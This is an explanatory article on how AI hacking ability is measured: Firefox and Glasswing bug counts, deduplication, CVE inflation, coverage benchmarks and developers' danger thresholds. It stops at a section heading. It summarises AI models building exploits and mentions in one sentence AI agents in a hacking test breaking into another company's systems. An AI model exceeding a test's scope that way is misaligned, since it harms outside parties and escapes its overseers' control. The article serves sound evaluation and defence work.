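# Counting Bugs and Setting Danger Thresholds: Two Ways of Evaluating AI Hacking Ability

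## What the two kinds of evaluation set out to measure

AI models can find security flaws in software and write programs that use those flaws to break into computers. Two groups test how well they do this. The security industry (software makers, companies that sell testing tools, independent researchers) has measured flaw-finding tools for decades, and it now applies the same measures to AI. But AI developers and government institutes want to know whether a model could do serious damage, either alone or by helping someone. The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute's tests grew from questions in a chat window to simulated attacks with many steps.

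The two groups often test the same models, sometimes on the same software, and use mostly the same terms, though they do not always mean the same thing by them.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Firefox, Mozilla's free web browser, is a convenient example for learning the terms. Every page it opens was written by a stranger, possibly with bad intentions, so its flaws matter. Mozilla has also given a detailed account of using AI to search it for flaws.

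A bug is any flaw in software, whether or not it matters for security, such as Firefox drawing a table slightly too wide. A vulnerability is a bug that someone could use to break a system's security, for instance to read private data or run their own code on the user's computer. The border between the two depends on how *vulnerability* is defined, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions. One covers "a bug, flaw, weakness, or exposure" that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another covers any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, which would make nearly every bug a vulnerability.

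A harmless bug can also become a vulnerability later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on. The mistake was introduced in 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it.

An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Firefox, for example, runs websites inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions. An attacker who takes over that process still needs another flaw to get out of it, and then has to deal with the operating system's defences. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a single serious bug is usually not enough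 to compromise the browser, and real attackers generally have to chain several exploits together.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic illustrates the gap between finding a flaw and taking over a computer. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 18 published Firefox security fixes and had them work backwards to the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced a file that crashed the unfixed code for 14 of the 18. For 8, it also built a working exploit that could read a file Firefox's JavaScript engine should have kept out of reach. The researchers tested only that engine, not the whole browser, so an attacker would have needed more flaws to take over a Firefox user's computer.

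A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. An N-day is a vulnerability already disclosed, usually with a fix available. N-days stay dangerous because people install fixes late and attackers can use the fix to locate the vulnerability. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive it. The median delay was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied.

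People use all these words loosely. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that its engineers had found using Mythos Preview. Mozilla's announcement called them "vulnerabilities", and its follow-up post mostly called them "bugs". Schneier on Security, a well-known security blog, ran the headline *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The headline is defensible, since Mozilla had not known of the flaws before, but readers could take it to mean 271 ways to break into a browser. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It reserves the low rating for bugs that are annoying but far from harming anyone, such as a safe crash.

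### Fuzzing and threat models

Before AI models could do this work, the main automatic way of finding such flaws was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The fuzzer starts with a collection of "seed" inputs, which for Firefox might be ordinary web pages. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program does something new, the fuzzer keeps the changed input and builds on it later. It repeats this until it reaches a goal or runs out of time.

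Fuzzing takes few resources and is surprisingly effective, but it depends on a visible sign that something went wrong. If a login page lets in the wrong person, nothing crashes, so a fuzzer will usually miss the flaw. Fuzzers also miss some memory errors. For years they missed one of the flaws that Mozilla later found with AI, in the code that lays out very large tables.

A threat model states who attacks, what they attack, what steps they take and what harm results. NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. In practice, people use the term broadly. For example, Mozilla rates bugs using a part of its threat model that is little more than one assumption, that with enough effort someone could exploit any memory error of certain kinds. Its engineers therefore rate such errors as high severity without building an exploit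 to check, which saves time and lowers the chance of dismissing a dangerous flaw.

AI developers set danger thresholds with much larger harms in mind. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, advises companies to start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They then write scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Finally, they identify the stages that hold attackers back today and consider whether a model would get attackers past them.

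### Two questions and the decisions behind them

Someone who buys or builds a security tool wants to know: does it find more real flaws for the money?

Counting bugs is a way to compare tools. Klees and colleagues describe how this works in research, where the inventor of a new fuzzer runs it and an existing one on the same programs and, ideally, counts the bugs each finds. Outside research, price also matters. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. A software maker can compare a figure like that with the cost of a human audit.

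The word "real" matters here because an AI model can write a plausible but false bug report in seconds, while a maintainer needs much longer to establish that it is wrong. Mozilla tried AI models such as GPT-4 on its code in earlier years and found that false alarms made them impractical at scale. This changed once its engineers let models write and run their own test cases, so that the system could discard any suspected bug it failed to reproduce.

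Companies use the answers to decide how to spend money and staff time. Besides choosing a tool, a company may run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and it then has to judge what each report is worth. Mozilla's bounty rules, like those for its AI search for bugs, allow someone reporting a sandbox escape to start with control of a sandboxed process. A finding can therefore qualify even if it supplies only one step of an attack.

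In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off the less risky ones. According to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services, a flaw's priority depends on whether it is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use it, whether they could automate the attack, and its technical impact. The deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, and the least risky flaws can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. A total count of vulnerabilities is of little use for this purpose, because agencies need to know which ones to fix first.

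A developer or a government looking at a new AI model has a different question: would releasing it let someone do severe harm?

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have each published a framework for how they will test for this and what they will do if the results suggest a problem. They can release the model, restrict it or delay it, and there are recent examples of each. Meta concluded in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that its openly available coding model did no better on hacking tests than other open models, and rated the risk as moderate. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine those exploits into complete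 attacks, more than its ability to find vulnerabilities.

OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, in August 2026. It released the model in September, after rating it at the "Critical" level of its own scale. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

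A mistake about a model's danger can be harder to undo than a mistake about which tool is best. A company that buys the second-best fuzzer wastes some money and can switch the next year, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take them back. The developer also has to judge the danger without knowing who the attackers will be, whereas the buyer can usually try the tool on its own code.

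### Six measures

Security engineers mostly rely on three measures. Vulnerabilities found is the number of real security flaws a tool detects. Coverage is the share of a program's code a test executes. Exploitability is whether, and how easily, someone can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

AI developers and safety institutes use three other terms. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools already available. Autonomy is how much of a task a model completes without human direction.

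The two kinds of evaluation overlap. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as an important marker in its thresholds, so a bug report can also serve as evidence about whether a model is safe to release.

### A tool, a piece of software, an attacker, a risk

The 271 flaws found in Firefox could be used to judge the tool that found them, Firefox itself, what an attacker could do with the same model, or the danger to the public. A good measure of one of these can be a poor measure of the others.

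The figure is fairly strong evidence about the tool. Mozilla shipped between 20 and 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, most of them from the 271. But the tool includes both AI models and the software Mozilla built around them to direct the search and filter the results. Mozilla credits the improvement both to better models and to this software. A tool's score also depends on what it searches. When Klees and colleagues compared two fuzzers, the newer one generally did better on a set of programming utilities but had no statistically significant advantage on image-processing programs.

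The same figure is weak evidence about Firefox. It rose in the spring of 2026 because the search changed, not because the browser had become many times buggier. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. The count also doesn't show how many flaws remain, and Mozilla does not think it has found them all. The failed attempts may be more useful for judging the software. Mozilla's logs contained many attempts to leave the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years, but these failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

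Besides finding flaws, an attacker has to choose a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. In April 2026, the month of the Firefox results, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out attacks by itself on well-defended networks. So a model could be exceptional at finding bugs but still unreliable at carrying out attacks. That gap may not last, since by August AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

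Question-and-answer tests can show what a model knows about hacking, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that on their own they may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which outside groups added supporting software to a model and reportedly got more hacking ability out of it than pre-release tests had found.

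Risk is the hardest of the four to measure. NIST, in a definition quoted by the US defence-industry group ND-ISAC, describes it as typically a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and a test score measures neither. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a method for estimating risk from test scores. The researchers first estimate the risk from a given type of attack without AI. They then break the attack into factors, choose a test that seems relevant to each, and estimate how the factor would change for an attacker using a model with a given score. They assume that the attacker has got past all of the model's safeguards. For their initial results, they had only two tests, each with 40 tasks, to use for all the factors.

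Because of this difficulty, AI developers mostly set thresholds for capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability as a less direct measure than risk, but one that is easier to test. Measuring capability leaves out much that matters to the people at risk. For example, the danger those 271 flaws pose to a Firefox user depends heavily on whether the user has installed version 150.

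## Vulnerabilities found: what is counted and what the count leaves out

Mozilla's 271 is a count of flaws that its engineers had already confirmed and fixed. Other people start counting much earlier, so two tools can have very different totals after doing similar work. A flaw can enter a count at any of these stages:

- **Raw crash:** an input has made the program crash. An AI model that reads code may instead record a suspected flaw, often called a candidate.
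- **Distinct bug:** someone has grouped together the crashes or candidates that have the same cause.
- **Confirmed vulnerability:** someone has reproduced the bug and judged that an attacker could use it.
- **Severity-rated vulnerability:** someone has estimated how much damage it could do.
- **Disclosed vulnerability:** the finder has told the software's maintainers, usually in private.
- **Fixed vulnerability:** the maintainers have released a correction.

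The total usually shrinks from one stage to the next, so a number means little until the reader knows which stage it comes from.

### Crashes and distinct bugs

One bug can crash a program in thousands of ways. If a program fails whenever a name is too long, each overlong name produces another crash report. Deduplication groups the reports that share a cause, so that each bug counts once. Ideally a person would work out the cause of every crash, but fuzzers produce too many crashes for that, so researchers usually rely on automatic rules of thumb.

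Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs, after using some rule to discard repeats. One popular rule, from the widely used fuzzer AFL, treats a crash as unique if the program took a step through its code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped a step common to all earlier crashes. Another rule, the stack hash, compares the last few function calls active when the program crashed.

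To test these rules, the researchers needed to know the true number of bugs. They chose an old version of cxxfilt, a utility that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable, because its developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They fuzzed it with AFL and a newer fuzzer, AFLFast, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique. Then they built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash after a fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix removed. They also checked by hand that each fix corrected only one bug.

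Nearly all of the 57,142 inputs came from nine bugs.

AFL's rule had therefore inflated the count by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashes did much better, but still produced 595 hashes for the nine bugs, 66 times the true number. About 16% of the hashes also matched more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one crash per hash could have discarded a real bug. One of the nine bugs caused only two crashes in the experiment, and both shared their hashes with crashes from other bugs.

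Errors like these can change which tool looks better. AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL, a highly significant difference. But its lead in actual bugs was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

Crash counts also depend on luck and starting conditions. On another program, Klees and colleagues got about 1,200 crashes from one AFL run and about 800 from one AFLFast run. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and almost 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three fifths of the surveyed papers seem to have compared single runs. The starting file also mattered. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small sample file.

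The nine bugs all came from one small program, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Much more evidence comes from Syzbot, a Google system that continuously fuzzes the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and files bug reports automatically. Syzbot puts two crashes in the same report if they happen in the same function and are of the same type. In *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2022), Mu, Wu and colleagues examined 3.24 million crashes that Syzbot had grouped into 2,526 reports. Like Klees and colleagues, they used the fixes to work out which reports had the same cause. They found 1,686 distinct bugs, so the number of reports overstated the number of bugs by about 50%. They also found that 47.1% of the reports shared a cause with at least one other, and that a single bug accounted for 45 reports.

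In about half of the duplicated bugs that the researchers analysed in detail, different inputs reached the same faulty code by different routes and crashed the program in different places. The duplicates also wasted people's time. For about one in six duplicated bugs, completely different groups of maintainers handled the separate reports. Some developers wrote incomplete fixes because they had seen only some of a bug's effects.

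Counting by fixes treats whatever one fix removes as one bug, so the count depends on how changes are divided into fixes. Klees and colleagues had to split one large change to cxxfilt into five fixes, and someone else might have divided it differently. They call the question of what counts as a distinct bug subjective, with no easy answer. This matters little when the alternative is wrong by a factor of thousands, but it could matter when comparing two good tools with similar results.

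### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported findings that prove real. If a tool reports 100 vulnerabilities and 90 are real, its precision is 90%.

Recall is the share of all existing vulnerabilities that the tool found. The same tool would have a recall of 45% if the software contained 200 vulnerabilities, and 1% if it contained 9,000. Testers want both numbers because a tool that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall but be useless.

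Anyone with enough time can measure precision by checking the findings. Measuring recall also requires the number of vulnerabilities the tool missed, which nobody knows for real software, so nobody can calculate recall from a count of finds, however large.

In the cxxfilt experiment, every run found the same three bugs, but no run found more than five of the other six. A tester who had seen only one run would have had no sign that any were missing. The total of nine was itself a minimum, since the researchers could count only bugs that at least one run had triggered, and a few inputs still crashed the newest version of the program. To measure recall properly, testers need software whose vulnerabilities they know in advance.

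### CVE numbers as proof of merit

Researchers who search real software for vulnerabilities often use CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for vulnerabilities, as outside evidence that their finds matter. Many organisations can issue these numbers, including software makers such as Microsoft. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences and found that 59 claimed at least one CVE, for a total of 662. They suspected that authors felt obliged to collect as many as possible.

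They picked 35 of the 59 papers at random and traced the 339 CVE numbers claimed in them. Maintainers had acknowledged 145 of the flaws (43%) and fixed all but two. Maintainers had ignored another 69 (20%), including 14 in projects that were abandoned or that hardly anyone used. A further 37 (11%) were invalid, mostly because they were duplicates or the maintainers did not accept that there was a bug. The remaining 88 (26%) were still marked "reserved", so their public entries had no details to check.

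These results aren't quite as bad as they look. Maintainers had acknowledged 58% of the flaws, excluding the reserved numbers, and 18 of the 35 papers listed only CVEs that maintainers had fixed. But false entries alarm users and make developers less willing to read the next report, and one maintainer complained of "fuzzer fake CVEs". Schloegel and colleagues also warn that weak claims push later researchers to claim similar numbers.

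CVE counts can also understate how many serious bugs have been found. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that the service had found in 316 projects by late 2020, and could link only 98 of them to CVE numbers. Many of the others were not serious, since about half mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. But the service had also found thousands of severe bugs, such as errors that could expose or corrupt a program's memory, and most of those had no CVE number either. Ding and Le Goues suggest that some developers don't know why CVEs matter or don't want to go through the process of requesting one.

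A CVE count therefore depends heavily on who requests CVE identifiers. A researcher who needs to impress reviewers will request them more often than a volunteer who has just fixed a bug.

### Project Glasswing, from flag to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, gives figures for almost every stage of a search for vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic ran the search with Mythos Preview, a model it had also made available to its partners. The model flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

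Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real, a precision of 90.6%, and agreed that 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) were high or critical in severity. The model had therefore overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws.

Anthropic projected from this sample that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" high or critical vulnerabilities. The calculation is simple:

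6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would hold up as well as the checked ones. That would be reasonable if the reviewers had chosen their 1,752 at random, but the update does not say how they chose them. If they began with the clearest cases, the rest would probably hold up less well. If only 40% of the unchecked findings held up, for example, the total would be about 2,900. The projection also assumes that every finding is a separate bug. But it leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, so the true figure could be higher.

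Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to maintainers. These include reports that no human had checked, so they are not all drawn from the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked to see findings without waiting for a human check, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unvetted reports, of which the model rated 175 high or critical.

Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days Anthropic allowed them before publishing a flaw. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. And many maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

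### What happened to the figures by November

Anthropic (2026) gave new totals for 2 November on its public dashboard, but these cover every level of severity, so they are not comparable with the 530 and the 75. The comparable May totals appear in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and in Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

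| Stage, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%. Human checking remained the bottleneck. Reviewers had looked at only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

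Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. Anthropic calls this the true positive rate. It is a generous form of precision because it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainers are unlikely to correct, perhaps because the program rarely runs the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable guide to impact, though a slow one.

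In November, three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, were lower than in October. Anthropic explained that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting the duplicates. It had also withdrawn some findings.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is a persistent critic of the programme. He tracks a second list that Anthropic publishes, a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. In September, Garrity counted two entries marked as duplicates (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November, he reported more than 1,600 in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's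 reports waited. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump more likely means that Anthropic had counted the same bugs twice, which is still a fair criticism of the earlier totals.

Garrity also counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and called the result a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same date. The 5,087 reports are a better basis than the 37,966 for judging how many flaws maintainers chose to fix, because most of the 37,966 never reached a maintainer.

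CVE numbers don't give a definitive count of vulnerabilities found. VulnCheck attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, using sources that included Linux development records and a manual search of security notices. Anthropic's dashboard had 230 CVEs and 503 advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and one finding can have both a CVE and an advisory. At least four findings on Anthropic's public list have two CVE numbers each.

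Outsiders also have trouble checking the findings. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Secrecy has a good reason, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the objection. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the description, but it would change if the description changed. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company did not rewrite the finding. This does not prove that the flaw was real or new. It also covers only the ledger's 7,349 entries, so outsiders cannot use it to check most of the 37,966.

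### What maintainers receive

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and for some time they have been receiving a flood of bad AI-generated reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the earlier reports as "mostly slop", slang for worthless AI-generated text. It links to a July 2025 blog post about "death by a thousand slops" by the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

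Anthropic replies that the reports are now good. The evidence for this is fairly strong where someone has checked the findings first. Reviewers in Project Glasswing confirmed more than nine in ten, though their definition was generous. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Cloudflare also knows its own code and can decide what counts as a bug.

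Unreviewed reports are a harder test. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000. It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They confirmed six of those, about a quarter, as low-severity vulnerabilities and decided that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

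VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on the 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers only findings that security firms reviewed, and OSS Scanner skips that review. A report that curl rejects as a vulnerability may also describe a real bug, which a security firm might have confirmed. Still, the curl figure is closer to what maintainers want to know, which is how many of the reports they receive are worth acting on. It comes from a single project and a small number of reports, so applying it to the other projects would be a mistake.

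Accurate reports can be a burden too. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. High and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average.

The older OSS-Fuzz data suggest that maintainers can handle large numbers of bugs if the reports are easy to use. Ding and Le Goues found that developers had fixed 78% of the bugs, half of those within about five days. This rate can't be fairly compared with Glasswing's 12%, because many of the OSS-Fuzz bugs were years old when the fixes were counted and the projects had chosen to take part. Developers fixed 88% of the bugs they could reliably reproduce but only 14% of the "flaky" ones, which appeared on some runs and not on others. A count of bugs found gives both kinds equal weight. Severity did not always predict how quickly developers fixed a bug.

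### Bug counts as advertising

In June 2025 XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, announced that its AI system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. Its users earn points when a company accepts a report and can lose points for invalid ones. XBOW had submitted more than a thousand reports, which its staff had reviewed first.

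This kind of ranking rewards volume, so a system that can test hundreds of websites at once has an advantage over a person who spends a month on one hard target. Having the software's owners judge the reports is a strength, but the ranking shows less about how difficult the flaws were to find. Because staff reviewed the AI system's reports, the ranking also reflects the precision of the company as a whole, and the system on its own might have had more reports rejected.

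Google reported a much smaller number for its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep. In August 2025 it announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in well-known open-source software such as FFmpeg. A human expert checked the reports before Google sent them to maintainers. Twenty new flaws in software that people have searched for years may be more impressive than hundreds in neglected code. But a list of successes leaves out how many targets the agent searched without finding anything, and what the search cost.

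By February 2026 such counts had become part of how companies introduce new models. On the day Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Three months later Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview. The second count is about twenty times the first, but that doesn't mean the model was twenty times better, because about 50 partners had joined the search and they were looking through different software.

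A count of vulnerabilities gives critical and minor flaws the same weight, and adding severity labels helps only a little. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anthropic's public list also includes a low-severity flaw in the same library, in which the program writes two bytes past the end of a block of memory.

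Totals from different companies also overlap. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches are finding the same bugs more often as models improve. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will therefore cut the time it gives maintainers from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. If two companies find the same flaw, both can advertise it, and adding their totals would count it twice. A company's total also includes flaws that a rival's model would have found anyway.

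This makes it difficult to tell from the totals which model is best. Schneier wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Glasswing's totals can't prove him wrong, because they don't include results from a second tool searching the same code with the same budget. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had also improved the software that directed the search.

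## Coverage and known-answer tests: estimating what a tool missed

Searching real software leaves a tool's recall unknown, and sometimes it turns up no bugs to compare. If two fuzzers run on a program for a week and neither finds a bug, the program may have few bugs, or the fuzzers may be poor or even completely broken.

Evaluators have therefore relied on two substitutes. One is coverage, the share of the program's code that a test executes. The other is the known-answer test, in which testers run the tool on software whose vulnerabilities they already know and count the ones it misses.

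### Coverage

If a program has 1,000 lines and a test runs 600 of them, the coverage is 60%. Researchers often count branches instead of lines. A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision. For example, a password check has one branch for a right password and another for a wrong one.

A fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a bad sign. High coverage is harder to interpret. Suppose a photo app uses this line to work out the average file size in an album:

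`average = total_size / number_of_photos`

A test with an album of ten photos executes the line and passes, so it covers 100% of this code. But it misses the only bug, which is that the program divides by zero and crashes when the album is empty.

### Whether more coverage means more bugs

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether the fuzzer that covers more code also finds more bugs. They ran each of 10 fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 C programs, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of computing time. They chose program versions known to have many bugs, because the fuzzers would have found nothing in most versions. Even so, no fuzzer found a bug in 7 of the 24 programs. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which two engineers, with the help of automatic grouping, reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

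Coverage and bug counts rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. A high correlation is less impressive here because both totals can only go up during a run.

Coverage did worse at identifying the best fuzzer. When the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs found, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They also compared fuzzers in pairs, keeping only pairs with statistically significant differences on both measures. The share of programs on which the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs was usually 10% to 20%. It fell to about 4% only when the differences on both measures were extremely clear (p ≤ 0.0001).

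This may be partly because coverage levels off early. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers reached most of the branches they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs after that. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which more than half the bugs were found in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, on at least ten programs.

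In 2026 Böhme returned to the question in the paper *In Bugs We Trust?* with a different group of researchers, including Madadi and Lee. They suspected that the bug counts were partly responsible for the disagreement. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's total may depend heavily on which programs are in the test.

They borrowed a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They repeated this for up to 10,000 different splits and called the average agreement the concordance. They did this for the 2022 data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and for Magma, a set of programs into which researchers have put old bugs back.

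| How the fuzzers were ranked | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|
| By coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs found on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage on one half and bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Coverage gave much more repeatable rankings than bug counts. On FuzzBench, the fuzzer that found the most bugs in one half often came fourth, fifth or sixth in the other.

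A repeatable ranking can still be useless: ranking fuzzers alphabetically would give the same order every time. The bottom row of the table therefore matters more. On FuzzBench, coverage predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in new programs better than past bug counts did. On Magma, the two were about equally good predictors. Coverage is therefore a better guide than the 2022 result suggested, though agreement of about 0.6 still leaves plenty of room for error.

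The number of test programs also matters a lot. When Madadi and colleagues compared bug-count rankings from one FuzzBench program with those from another, the agreement was 0.07, which is close to chance. One fuzzer beating another on a single program is therefore very weak evidence that it will do so on other programs.

Both studies used C and C++ programs, and almost all the tools were similar fuzzers. Coverage is harder to apply to AI models, because a model can spot a flaw by reading the code without running it, and can also read every line of a program while understanding little of it.

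### The rising cost of each new bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give software makers a reason to be careful about skipping these comparisons and concluding that few bugs are left once a fuzzer stops finding them. They analysed more than four years of computing time on nearly 300 open-source programs and found that using more machines has two very different effects.

With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding additional bugs in the original time requires multiplying the number of machines for each one. If one more bug takes twice the machines, two more take four times as many, and ten more take 1,024 times as many. Additional bugs are harder to find because a fuzzer first finds the bugs that many inputs trigger, leaving the ones that hardly any input triggers. Coverage follows the same pattern.

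Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of using thousands of machines by calculating from real runs what would have happened if the fuzzer had produced inputs faster. They assumed that the machines could share discoveries instantly, so more machines would be needed in practice.

In the paper's imaginary example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By the paper's estimate, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug.

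This should reassure the defender only about attackers who use the same fuzzer. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, it may have run out of only the bugs it is good at finding. The flaw in Firefox's table code survived years of fuzzing, and Mozilla found it after switching to a different method.

### Putting real bugs back

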